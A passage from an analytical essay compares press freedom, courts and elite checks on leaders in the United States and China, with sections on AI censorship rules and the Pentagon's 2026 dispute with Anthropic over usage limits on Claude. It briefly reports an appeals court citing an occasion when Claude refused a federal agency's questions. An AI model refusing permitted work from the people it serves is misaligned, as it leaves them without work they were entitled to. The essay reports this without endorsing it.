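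Federal prosecutors have charged journalists too. Don Lemon, formerly of CNN, and two others face charges over a protest at a church in St Paul, Minnesota, in January 2026. Prosecutors accuse them of helping to disrupt a service, but the three say they were there to report. In *The U.S. government has declared open season on the news media*, a polemic from the Freedom of the Press Foundation, Vogus calls the charges bogus. She also cites two cases in which the government backed down. Prosecutors dropped charges against John Abernathy, a photographer whom agents arrested at another Minnesota protest. The Justice Department found no legal basis for an FBI "stalking" investigation of Elizabeth Williamson, a *New York Times* reporter who had asked the FBI director's girlfriend to comment on a story about him.

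The administration argues that access to the White House is a privilege, that broadcasters owe duties to the public and that leaks endanger security. Earlier presidents used some of the same powers. The Obama Justice Department secretly obtained the phone records of Associated Press journalists, for example. The current president says more openly than his predecessors that he is punishing coverage he dislikes, and more agencies have acted against the press at once.

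### Critical reporting that still had an effect

In March 2025 the editor of *The Atlantic* revealed that senior officials had mistakenly added him to a group chat where they discussed plans to bomb Yemen. Trump moved his national security adviser out of the job about five weeks later. That November *The Washington Post* reported that American forces had killed the survivors of a first strike on an alleged drug boat, and the Republican-led armed services committees in Congress promised inquiries. A year later Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman, accused Hegseth of high crimes, partly over such strikes, as Columbia Journalism Review's *The press vs. the Pentagon, redux* recounts.

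In April 2026 Trump said that an outlet must name its source or "go to jail", and in May he called reporting on the war with Iran "treasonous" (U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Trump targets news media, punishing critical coverage of his second term*). Reporters continued to cover the war's toll, including the deaths of at least 21 American service members. Voters knew about that toll when they gave the Democrats sweeping victories in November, though press coverage cannot fully explain the result because the war was unpopular for several reasons, including higher petrol prices.

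Rival companies have also defended one another. When Trump imposed the September ban, ABC, CBS, CNN, Fox and NBC suspended the television coverage they share at the White House, even though Chinese President Xi Jinping was visiting Washington. The Justice Department then began investigating whether the suspension was an illegal boycott. CBS News reported on this investigation of its own network in *Justice Department investigating TV networks over suspension of press pool*, in the week that Ellison completed his purchase of CNN.

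### How the party controls news in China

American officials mostly put pressure on independent news organisations, whereas the Chinese state decides who may publish. China's publishing regulations require every newspaper and magazine to have a sponsor that the state recognises, so a private citizen cannot legally start one. Rules from 2017 also require licences for online news and bar private companies from doing their own news reporting. Since 2018 the Communist Party's Central Propaganda Department has directly controlled the body that regulates the press.

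The department also tells editors which stories to ignore and which to cover only with copy from Xinhua, the state news agency. Magazines and book publishers must clear "major topics", including national security and social stability, before they print. Journalists need a state press card. In 2016 Xi told the main state outlets that they must "bear the party's surname", meaning that they must be loyal to the party first.

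Some critical reporting survives in China, mostly about companies and local officials. In 2024 *The Beijing News* revealed that tankers had carried fuel and then cooking oil without being cleaned in between, and the central government ordered an investigation. Such stories help the leadership discipline its subordinates. A newspaper that investigated the leadership itself would lose its editors or its licence, and its reporters could be charged with crimes against the state, as many of the journalists now in Chinese prisons were.

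Hong Kong had a free press when Beijing imposed a national security law on the city in June 2020. A year later, police raided *Apple Daily*, the largest pro-democracy newspaper, and the authorities froze its assets. The paper closed within days. Stand News, an online outlet, closed after a raid in December 2021, and a court convicted two of its editors of sedition in 2024. Jimmy Lai, the founder of *Apple Daily*, has been in prison since late 2020 and recently received a 20-year sentence, the heaviest for any journalist in the territory, according to World Media Group's *2026 RSF World Press Freedom Index* (2026). RSF now ranks Hong Kong 140th, a fall of 122 places.

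Hong Kong's best-known independent newsrooms closed within eighteen months of Beijing's 2020 national security law. Their closure is the clearest recent evidence of what the Chinese Communist Party does when it gains full control over a free press. It also shows how fast a free press can disappear, though Hong Kong's voters had no power to replace the government that wrote the law.

### Political limits on AI models

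China applies similar controls to AI. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require companies that offer AI to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and to restrict content that might subvert state power, encourage secession or disrupt social order. The measures also cover training data, and the legal scholar Ge Chen concludes that companies must in effect leave out material the party considers politically sensitive. *China's AI Governance Ambitions and Their Implications for Free Expression* (Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama, 2025) describes the result as "censorship by design".

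A technical standard from February 2024 tells Chinese companies to build a bank of at least 2,000 questions to test their models' censorship, and to make sure that at least 90% of a sample of the answers are acceptable. Companies whose services could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the state. A Chinese user who asks DeepSeek, a leading Chinese model, about a forbidden subject is therefore likely to get a refusal or the official account.

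The United States has no comparable law, and courts would probably strike one down under the First Amendment, which protects speech from government control. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama, who work at a free speech institute, ranked the United States first of six major jurisdictions for protecting expression in AI, and China last. But the Trump administration has tried to influence what AI models output. A 2025 executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", requires AI models bought by federal agencies to be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. The order denounces diversity programmes at length, but its requirements are mild. Companies can largely comply by disclosing how they specify and evaluate their models, and the order does not cover models they sell to other customers.

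A second order, from December 2025, challenges state AI laws. It directs the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs". This could protect companies from state censorship, but it could also let federal officials decide which outputs are truthful.

Informal pressure may matter more than either order. Meta ended its American fact-checking programme in January 2025. When a reporter asked Trump whether his threats against Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had caused the change, he answered "Probably." AI companies that want federal contracts, export licences or merger approvals could face the same kind of pressure as CBS's owner. So far there is much less evidence that the government has changed what American chatbots say than what ABC broadcasts.

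### Could a citizen learn of misuse and publish it?

Much of what the world knows about AI policing in Xinjiang came from outside China. In 2019 Human Rights Watch, based in New York, took apart an app that police there used and found that it flagged people for behaviour as ordinary as using too much electricity. Journalists abroad later published leaked party documents about the same system. No newspaper in China could follow up. Radio Free Asia, which the US Congress funds, has helped fill this gap and was among the first to report the mass detention of Uyghurs. The administration's deep cuts to international broadcasting also leave Chinese citizens with fewer sources of news.

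American journalists have been able to expose how their own police use surveillance. In January 2020 *The New York Times* revealed that hundreds of police forces were using Clearview AI, a face recognition tool built from billions of photographs taken from websites. Civil liberties groups sued, and in 2022 the company agreed to stop selling access to its database to most private businesses. A reporter who uncovered something similar today could still publish it, and a rival newsroom could run the story if the reporter's own editors were afraid to. But uncovering it would be harder, because officials who knew of the misuse would have more reason to fear a leak investigation than they did in 2024.

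The American press would be as restricted as China's only if the government could stop publication or imprison people for it. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to block newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Courts would have to abandon that precedent, or the government would have to defy them. Prosecutors would also have to start jailing reporters for publishing secrets. No newspaper reporter has been convicted of that, but one might be under current law, since Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, pleaded guilty under the Espionage Act in 2024.

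Newspapers, non-profit newsrooms, websites and foreign outlets don't need an FCC licence, and they could still publish even if the president's allies bought every television network. But Americans could lose much of the practical benefit of a free press sooner if officials who see AI being misused become too afraid to tell a reporter.

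## Can courts stop the government in each country?

After a misuse of power is exposed, someone with authority still has to order the government to stop, and in the United States that is usually a judge. A single federal judge can block a president's policy within hours, and V-Dem's experts lowered their ratings of American courts far less in 2025 than their ratings of Congress. But judges have no police force of their own. Their power depends on whether higher courts uphold their rulings and whether officials then obey.

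### Wins and losses since January 2025

Plaintiffs had filed more than 700 lawsuits against the second Trump administration by the spring of 2026, according to AP. Judges had at least temporarily blocked the government in roughly 250 of them, an estimate based on the proportions in University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Trump flouts lower court rulings in unprecedented display of executive power* (2026), which summarizes AP's research. Just Security's *The “Presumption of Regularity” in Trump Administration Litigation (4th edition)* (2025), which is kept up to date, reports 91 cases up to March 2026 in which courts found a decision "arbitrary and capricious", meaning that the government agency had no adequate reasons for it.

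When a district judge rules against the government, it can ask a higher court for a stay, which suspends the ruling while the appeal continues. By the end of 2025 the administration had taken about thirty such requests to the Supreme Court and had won, at least in part, roughly four out of five of those the justices decided. The justices often did not fully explain their decisions, as The Week's *How robust is the rule of law in the US?* notes. These orders allowed the government, among other things, to cut research grants and to deport people to countries other than their own (Verfassungsblog's *Losing Liberal Democracy* (2026) lists several such orders).

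The White House treats this record as proof that district judges are biased, but the government chose which defeats to take to the Supreme Court, and thirty is a small share of 250. Many of the suits are unfinished, so there is no final reversal rate yet. A stay decides only what happens while a case continues, but that may be all that matters to someone on a deportation flight.

### Three Supreme Court decisions

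In *Trump v. CASA* (June 2025), the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that district judges may not issue nationwide injunctions, orders that suspend a policy for everyone in the country. Trump had ordered agencies to stop recognising some children born in the United States as citizens, and several judges had blocked the order nationwide. Since the ruling, a judge can generally protect only the people who sued. Plaintiffs can still bring a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, and a judge in New Hampshire soon used one to block the citizenship order again. The ruling matters more for secret uses of AI, because people who do not know that a system has flagged them cannot sue, and an order that protects only the plaintiffs would not help them.

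The president's clearest defeat came in February 2026, when the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that a 1977 law on economic emergencies did not allow him to impose tariffs. He had used it to tax imports from most of the world at rates he set himself. Two justices he had appointed joined the majority. He then rebuilt his tariffs on about 60 countries under other laws, according to Head Topics' *Trump administration uses legal jujitsu to outmaneuver courts and win policy goals*. Those laws are more restrictive. One, from 1974, caps the tariff at 15% and ends it after 150 days unless Congress extends it. The ruling therefore returned some control to Congress, though it did not end the policy.

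The Supreme Court greatly enlarged the president's power in *Trump v. Slaughter* (June 2026). Congress had created the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) with five members from both parties, whom a president could dismiss only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Court upheld that restriction in *Humphrey's Executor* in 1935, and Congress later set up many other agencies on the same model. Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic members in March 2025 without claiming any such fault, and one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. The Court ruled against her 6 to 3 and overturned the 1935 decision. As Sidley's *The End of the Independent Agency* (2026) explains, Congress can no longer require a president to have cause for dismissing the heads of agencies that exercise executive power.

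Chief Justice John Roberts exempted the Federal Reserve, which sets interest rates. The same day, he wrote the majority opinion in a second case that kept Lisa Cook on the Fed's board. Trump had tried to dismiss her over alleged false statements on mortgage agreements, according to the law firm Paul Weiss.

Defenders of *Slaughter*, who tend to accept the unitary executive theory, think the Court has restored the Constitution's original design. Smith (2026), in *Trump v. Slaughter*, stresses that the removal power belongs to "any president" and calls the 1935 precedent long discredited. Critics reply that Congress made agencies like the FTC independent so that no president could turn them on his enemies. When the Court let Slaughter's dismissal stand in September 2025 while it considered the case, Justice Elena Kagan warned in dissent that Trump might extinguish the agencies' "bipartisanship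 and independence" (BBC's *US Supreme Court ruling lets Trump fire top official on FTC*). Democracy Docket expects him to seek absolute control over the regulators of banks, campaign finance and broadcasting (*Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*).

The defenders have a serious constitutional argument, but the critics are right about the effect on the balance of power. The same commission polices AI companies' claims, and a president can now dismiss any member who investigates his allies. A later president could not easily repair this, because Congress cannot restore the old protection by passing a law. Restoring it would take a new majority on the Court or a constitutional amendment.

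### How often officials disobey

AP found that judges had ruled the US government in violation of their orders in 31 lawsuits over fifteen months, and that officials eventually backed down in about a third of them (Fortune, 2026). Former judges and legal scholars could recall at most a few violations in the whole term of any other recent president. Just Security lists 34 cases up to March 2026, including some in which a judge voiced concern without a formal finding. *The Washington Post* found a much higher proportion in 2025, about a third of more than 160 suits, but it counted accusations of defiance as well as findings (AlterNet, *'Shocking': New report reveals scope of Trump's 'intentional noncompliance' with courts*).

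There are far more immigration cases. A habeas corpus petition asks a judge to decide whether the government may lawfully hold someone. In April, *Three Hundred Habeas Cases in Which the Government Has Defied Court Orders* (Pompilio and Wittes, 2026) presented a database of such cases, and by June Just Security had counted at least 740. No court or agency keeps a national record, so the true figure could be much higher.

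The number of cases partly explains the violations. Immigration petitions rose from 66 in January 2025 to 6,621 in January 2026, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Judge Condemns ICE Over ‘Unimaginable’ Failures*. In December 2026 Jason Pulliam, a Trump-appointed judge in Texas, wrote that violations had reached "a nearly unimaginable level". The government had deported a man to Honduras after Pulliam ordered it to wait. Pulliam accepted that officials had not meant to disobey and declined to punish them, but the man was still in Honduras. The workload doesn't excuse everything, though, because the government chose to detain so many people without the staff to handle their cases.

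Other violations look deliberate. In September 2026 another Trump-appointed judge held the administration in contempt (formally found that it had disobeyed a court) for deporting a 19-year-old asylum seeker to El Salvador a second time, in breach of three orders (Raw Story's *Trump's own appointee holds his admin in contempt* (2026)). The longest dispute concerns flights that took Venezuelans to a Salvadoran prison in March 2025. Judge James Boasberg found probable cause for criminal contempt, and after more than a year of appeals, judges moved in June 2026 to revive the case, according to Raw Story.

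The administration also wins by moving faster than the courts. In October 2025 it demolished the East Wing of the White House in three days to make room for a ballroom, and construction then ran 20 hours a day with 250 workers. When the dispute reached the Supreme Court in August 2026, the government told the justices that the building was about 65% complete. Roberts wrote that the project was probably unlawful, but construction continued. A judge would face a similar problem with an AI system that had already sorted millions of people into lists.

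Courts also depend on officials to tell them the truth. Under a doctrine called the presumption of regularity, judges assume that officials act honestly unless there is clear evidence otherwise. Just Security found 90 cases in which judges distrusted what the government told them, and several judges have said they no longer make that assumption. This distrust is healthy, but it doesn't give judges another easy way to learn what a classified system does.

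The White House denies there is a problem. Its spokeswoman said that it would "continue to comply with lawful court rulings" and that higher courts had overturned unlawful ones (UNB's *DEFYING LOWER COURT RULINGS*). The word "lawful" leaves a large loophole for orders that officials consider unlawful, which still bind the government until a higher court suspends or overturns them.

Legal experts mostly disagree with the White House. Bright Line Watch's *Erosion of the rule of law in Trump's second term* (2026) surveyed 21 federal judges, 113 prominent lawyers and 193 law professors, and eight in ten said that officials fail to comply with court orders somewhat or very often. The sample is small and leans heavily to one side, with only 34 legal conservatives. They rated the rule of law about as highly as in 2015 and were the only group that did not think disobedience was more common than under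 Biden. But a majority of them still thought Trump's second term was a greater threat to the rule of law than Biden's presidency.

### Party leadership of China's courts

Chinese courts are part of the system they would have to restrain. Article 131 of the constitution protects them from interference by government agencies, organisations and individuals, but in practice it does not protect them from the Communist Party. Party committees select court presidents, and the local legislature then formally appoints them. Each court has its own party group, and a committee of its senior judges can decide difficult cases that other judges heard.

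The party supervises the courts, along with the police, prosecutors and security services, through political-legal committees at every level from the county to the centre. A committee can bring these agencies together to agree before trial how to handle a sensitive case. The head of the central political-legal committee, Chen Wenqing, used to run the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence agency. The president of the Supreme People's Court is a member of the committee and ranks below him. Party regulations from 2019 call for the party's "absolute leadership" over all this work.

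In a 2018 speech that the party journal *Qiushi* published the next year, Xi Jinping said that China must never follow the Western path of "constitutionalism", "separation of powers" and "judicial independence". Zhou Qiang, then president of the Supreme People's Court, had told judges in 2017 to resist the same ideas. A Chinese judge who claimed independence from the party would therefore be defying the leadership's stated policy as well as risking their career.

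Chinese courts convicted about 1.66 million people in 2023 and acquitted about 800, a conviction rate above 99.9%. That rate is of limited use for comparing the two countries, because American federal courts also acquit very few defendants. About nine in ten plead guilty, often in return for a lighter sentence. The countries differ more clearly in contested cases. American courts acquitted about one in six of the federal defendants who went to trial in fiscal year 2022.

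Political cases show the difference more clearly. More than 90% of the experts in the Bright Line Watch survey thought the prosecutions of James Comey, a former FBI director, and Letitia James, New York's attorney general, were politically motivated. A judge dismissed both cases in November 2025 because the prosecutor had no valid appointment. In China, the police detained or questioned about 300 human rights lawyers and activists in a campaign that began in July 2015. Courts later convicted several of them of subversion, so fewer lawyers remain to bring cases against the state.

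### Cases that people can win in China

Most lawsuits in China have nothing to do with politics, and courts often decide them fairly. *Many Things You Know about Patent Infringement Litigation in China Are Wrong* (Bian 2018) found that patent holders won about 80% of the 2014 decisions it studied, and that foreign companies did at least as well as Chinese ones. Chinese courts have also sided with workers whose employers replaced them with AI.

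Under the Administrative Litigation Law, in force since 1990, Chinese citizens can also sue officials over decisions such as fines, land seizures and refused permits. Chinese scholars estimated in 2014 that plaintiffs won fewer than one case in ten. A revision of the law the next year made it harder for courts to turn suits away, and later estimates usually fall between 10% and 20%. Some plaintiffs recorded as losing had already received a settlement.

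Xi has strengthened the courts against local governments. Reforms that began in 2014 moved control of many courts' budgets and appointments from counties and cities to provinces, and judges now have to record attempts by officials to influence a case. These changes help someone whose house a county government wants to demolish, and they also help the central government make local officials follow its rules.

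The protection does not extend to cases that threaten the leadership's interests. Courts cannot hear challenges to national defence or foreign policy decisions, strike down a law as unconstitutional or, as a rule, hear a suit against a party body. Even a commercial case can be dangerous for a judge. In 2018 Wang Linqing, a judge on the Supreme People's Court, alleged that files from a dispute over mining rights worth billions of yuan had vanished from his office. Two months later he confessed on state television to taking them himself.

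International rankings reflect this split between ordinary justice and limits on power. The World Justice Project surveys households and legal experts for its Rule of Law Index. *The United States Ranks 27 out of 143* (World Justice Project, 2025) put the country 36th for constraints on government powers, which include the limits that courts and legislatures place on the executive. A year earlier, China ranked 132nd of 142 on that measure (World Justice Project, 2024). The gap was much smaller for civil justice, where the same two editions ranked the United States 37th and China 70th.

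The 2026 WJP Rule of Law Index ranks the United States 30th overall and China 92nd (The Indian Express, *WJP Rule of Law Index 2026*, 2026). The American score fell 1.8% to 0.67, and the country dropped ten places for civil justice, to 47th. Judicial limits on government weakened in 63% of the countries in the index (La Opinión, *Índice mundial alerta sobre retroceso del Estado de derecho*, 2026), so some of the American decline is part of a wider trend.

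### Would the head of government obey a court?

No Chinese court has ruled against Xi or any previous party leader, and none has the authority to hear such a case. The courts therefore could not stop a leader who used AI against his rivals.

American courts have ruled against presidents many times. They usually address their orders to officials rather than to the president, following an 1867 Supreme Court decision. When the Court ruled against Harry Truman in 1952, he immediately returned the steel mills he had seized. Richard Nixon handed over the recordings that led to his resignation in 1974, although his lawyer had hinted that he might not.

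Trump's record is more mixed, but he has obeyed the Supreme Court in several important cases. Customs officers stopped collecting the emergency tariffs within days of the ruling, and Cook is still at the Federal Reserve. The most relevant case for AI was about deploying soldiers. In October 2025 a judge barred Trump from sending Oregon's National Guard to Portland. His administration tried to send troops from California and Texas instead, which the judge called a "direct contravention" of her order. In December the Supreme Court refused to let him deploy the Guard in Chicago. About a week later he announced he was withdrawing the Guard from Chicago, Portland and Los Angeles.

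His officials have been slower to obey lower courts, and sometimes the Supreme Court. In April 2025 the justices told the government to facilitate the return of Kilmar Abrego Garcia, whom it had mistakenly deported to El Salvador. His return took about two months, during which the trial judge found a "willful and bad faith refusal" to provide information. After Judge Kelly suspended the White House ban on three news outlets, officials turned away some of their reporters within hours, according to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *FPF comments on White House's defiance of judge's media ban smackdown*. The outlets seem to have regained most of their access since. In another case that autumn, government advertisements praising Trump ran nearly 400 times after a judge had banned them. The Justice Department apologised the next day, blamed a missed email and said the advertisements had stopped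 (Common Dreams' *Trump DOJ Apologizes After Taxpayer-Funded Propaganda Ads Defy Judge's Order to Stop*).

On this evidence, Trump would probably obey a clear Supreme Court order after some delay, while trying to reach the same goal another way. A district judge's order is less likely to work, especially if the harm happens quickly. Judges can fine or even jail officials who refuse to comply, but the marshals who would arrest them work for the Justice Department, and the president can pardon criminal contempt, as Trump did for the Arizona sheriff Joe Arpaio in 2017.

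None of the court orders the president has obeyed so far would have removed him from office. If one did, its effect would depend on whether soldiers, marshals and civil servants obeyed the court or the president. Article II of the Constitution puts them under his authority, and *Slaughter* has made it easier for him to dismiss agency heads who side with the court.

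## Who in each country can refuse or replace the leader?

A court order against a president takes effect only if people with power of their own act on it. A leader's orders also depend on other people, because no leader can personally collect taxes or arrest every opponent. Every leader therefore relies on a coalition of officers, officials, party figures and rich supporters, who might one day refuse.

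In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Milan Svolik argues that dictators depend on allies who can remove them. Of the 303 authoritarian leaders he studied who lost power by irregular means between 1946 and 2008, insiders removed 205 and popular uprisings removed 32. Allies can therefore restrain a dictator by threatening a coup, but only while they can see what he is doing and are strong enough to act together. A careful leader takes a little power at a time, never enough to make a coup worth the risk, until his allies are too weak to threaten him.

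In *How Dictatorships Work* (2018), Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz measured the same process using observable signs. They looked at whether the leader chooses the members of the party's top committee, whether that committee merely approves his decisions, and whether he personally controls the security services. They also looked at whether he promotes officers for loyalty and imprisons other officers without a fair trial. The more of these signs a country shows, the closer it is to personalist rule, in which one person, rather than a party or an army, controls appointments and policy. Their earlier research found that another dictatorship follows more often after the fall of a personalist dictator than after the fall of a ruling party.

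Both books are about dictatorships, but their central question applies to any government. Elite competition exists where some people and institutions have power that the leader did not give them and cannot easily take away, and where some of them have enough power to refuse or replace him. This competition matters for AI because advanced systems could one day do the work that leaders now need other people to do.

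### Congress and the 2026 midterms

Congress has more power to refuse a president than any other American body, but it hardly used that power in 2025. Democrats won control of both chambers in the election of 3 November 2026. Before the election, Republicans held the Senate by 53 to 47 and the House of Representatives by 218 to 212 (Financial Express' *US Midterms 2026* (2026)). By the next day Democrats had taken seven Republican Senate seats, for a total of at least 54, and led by 228 to 139 in the House with 68 races undecided (The Indian Express' *US midterm election results 2026* (2026)). The Associated Press estimated that they would finish with about 255 House seats (Mesa's *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (2026)). They won Senate races in Kansas, South Carolina and Texas, where no Democrat had won statewide for more than thirty years.

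States and counties run American elections, which limits a president's power over them. In March 2025 Trump ordered that the federal voter registration form require documents proving citizenship, but judges blocked the requirement. The Justice Department sued more than twenty states to obtain their voter lists. At Trump's urging, Texas redrew its congressional districts in 2025 to give Republicans about five more seats, and California's voters then approved a new map that favoured Democrats. Democrats still won one of the targeted Texas seats, the 35th district.

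Before the election, Trump warned that large numbers of non-citizens would vote, and he filed lawsuits in Alaska and California. Democrats expected him to dispute a defeat, as he had in 2020. Instead, he told Fox News on election night that he would accept the results, according to AP's *Democrats win the US House and Senate*. He also blamed the Republican candidates and called the outcome a "giant step back in history", quoted in the headline of CBS News' *2026 midterm election live updates* (2026).

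The election is strong evidence against the view that the United States has already become a competitive authoritarian regime. Opposition parties sometimes win in such regimes, but they rarely take both chambers of a legislature while also winning in the ruling party's safest territory. But a landslide can hide a modest tilt toward the ruling party that would decide a close race. A president who accepts a midterm defeat also keeps his job, so 2028 will be a harder test, because accepting defeat then would mean handing over the presidency.

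From January the new majorities can investigate the administration, deny it funding and, in the Senate, reject its nominees. Party leaders plan inquiries into senior officials, and AP names Hegseth and Elon Musk, the owner of SpaceX and a former Trump adviser, as possible targets. But if an official ignores a subpoena, Congress normally asks the Justice Department, which the president controls, to prosecute. Trump can also veto bills. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House, where Democrats would be about 35 short, and 67 in the Senate, where they would be about 13 short.

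Removing a president is harder still. The House can impeach him by a simple majority, but 67 senators must vote to convict, so about thirteen Republicans would have to join the Democrats. Seven did at Trump's trial in 2021, after his supporters attacked the Capitol, and the vote fell ten short of conviction. Only one of those seven, Lisa Murkowski of Alaska, will still be in the Senate in January. Susan Collins of Maine lost her seat to a Democrat in November, and Bill Cassidy's seat in Louisiana went to Julia Letlow, a Republican Trump had endorsed.

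In practice, Congress can now obstruct Trump but is very unlikely to replace him. The Twenty-second Amendment bars anyone from being elected president more than twice, so his presidency is due to end in January 2029. He has mused about a third term, which would require amending the Constitution or defying it.

### The president's party, the opposition and the states

Trump's control over Republican nominations is one of the more personalist features of American politics. A Republican who defies him risks losing the next primary, the election in which a party's voters choose their candidate. In Texas he backed Ken Paxton, the state's attorney general, against the sitting Republican senator, John Cornyn (Outlook India's *US Midterm Election Results 2026* (2026)). Paxton won the nomination and then lost the general election. Trump had also strongly backed the losing candidate in South Carolina.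 A dictator who fills his party with loyalists doesn't risk losing seats this way, because voters cannot reject them.

Some Republicans outside Washington have refused Trump. In December 2025, the Republican-controlled Indiana Senate rejected a congressional map he had demanded. Twenty-one Republicans voted against it, although he had threatened to back primary challengers to those who did.

The opposition recovered quickly. In 2025 Democrats had no clear leader, and only 27% of registered voters viewed the party favourably in an NBC News poll, the lowest figure since 1990. The party is still divided. Mesa counts at least five new members of Congress backed by the Democratic Socialists of America, and they will sit alongside moderates who won in states that Trump carried. These divisions may make it hard for the party to govern, but it needs much less agreement to oppose.

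Democrats will also hold most of the fifty governorships for the first time since 2010, according to International Business Times' *Democrats Flip House and Senate in 2026 Midterms* (2026). Governors don't get their power from the president. They normally command their state's National Guard, and state prosecutors can bring charges that the president cannot pardon. However, states depend on federal money, and a president can sometimes take control of their Guard units, as the disputes in Oregon and Illinois showed.

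### The armed forces

American officers swear an oath to the Constitution rather than to the president, and they must disobey orders that are clearly illegal. In June 2020 Defense Secretary Mark Esper publicly opposed invoking the Insurrection Act to use active-duty soldiers against protesters, and Trump did not invoke it. He dismissed Esper five months later.

Trump has since made such refusals riskier. In February 2025 he removed General Charles Q. Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, more than two years before Brown's term was due to end. Hegseth then replaced the top lawyers of the army and air force, who advise commanders on what the law allows. In November 2025 six Democratic members of Congress, all veterans of the military or intelligence agencies, made a video reminding troops that they could refuse illegal orders. Trump called it "seditious behavior, punishable by death".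 Hegseth tried to lower the retirement rank of one of them, Senator Mark Kelly, but a judge stopped him, and a grand jury in Washington declined to charge the six.

These changes make it less likely that a senior officer would object, though nobody outside the army can measure by how much. But most officers earned their promotions under several presidents, and they know another will take office in 2029.

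### The Pentagon against Anthropic

The most direct test of whether an AI company can refuse the American government began as a contract dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The company received a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms for military customers allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning the use of weapons that kill without a human decision. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not directly see how the Pentagon used its models, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

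In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that surveillance law predates what AI makes possible and that Claude was not reliable enough to run weapons by itself. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it disagreed.

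Hegseth met him on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to compel the company to provide Claude without the limits. The threats were contradictory because they implied that the company was both a danger and indispensable.

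Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". Hegseth announced the designation and barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even work unrelated to the military. The formal decision came on 3 March and relied on two laws, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits.

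In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* quotes her as saying that the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude" if it was worried about its chain of command. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. The government's only justification was a four-page memorandum written after two of the three actions it defended. Before she ruled, the government's lawyers had conceded that Anthropic could not access Claude once the Pentagon had installed it, and that Claude was no riskier than other models of its kind. Lin found that the government had punished the company for its speech, denied it a fair hearing and misapplied the law, and she issued a permanent injunction.

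The second case went straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court declined to suspend the designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing military technology during a war (Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*). On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one, with two Trump appointees in the majority.

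The result differs from Lin's mainly because the laws differ. Lin applied a law on sabotage by an "adversary", while the D.C. Circuit applied one that covers manipulation by "any person", as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains. The majority held that a supplier can be a risk without hostile intent. It cited an occasion when Claude had refused a federal agency's questions and Anthropic's objection that a possible operation would break its terms of use, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The dissenting judge thought the law required malice. The majority also decided that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because the company campaigned for AI safety, whereas Lin had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same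 events.

The rulings leave Anthropic partly protected. Lin's injunction still blocks the wider ban, but the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own contracts, and its contractors face legal risk if they use it. On 13 October the company asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

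Anthropic refused, and more than nine months later it is still selling its models, publishing its views and suing the government. Retired officers, 149 former judges, technology trade associations and civil liberties groups filed briefs supporting it, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Employees of its competitors OpenAI and Google also filed in support, in a personal capacity.

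But the refusal did more to limit Anthropic's own conduct than to protect Americans from surveillance. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. It accepted use of its models for all lawful purposes, although it said its contract also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. One company's refusal constrains a government only if its rivals refuse too, or if its model is much better than theirs. The Pentagon's continued interest in Anthropic's Mythos model suggests the quality of its models gives the company some leverage.

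The punishment could also discourage other companies from refusing the government. Seventeen former national security officials told the appeals court that its ruling lets any administration "punish any company that falls out of favor" (MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). Most of the best-known signatories served Democratic presidents, but a future Democratic administration could use the same power.

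The government has a reasonable argument about principle. Voters choose the president, not Amodei, and a commander who depends on software during a battle should not have to wonder whether its maker will object. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may buy from whomever it likes, but she objected to the ban on contractors' unrelated business with the company, which went far beyond choosing another supplier.

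### Technology owners who side with the president

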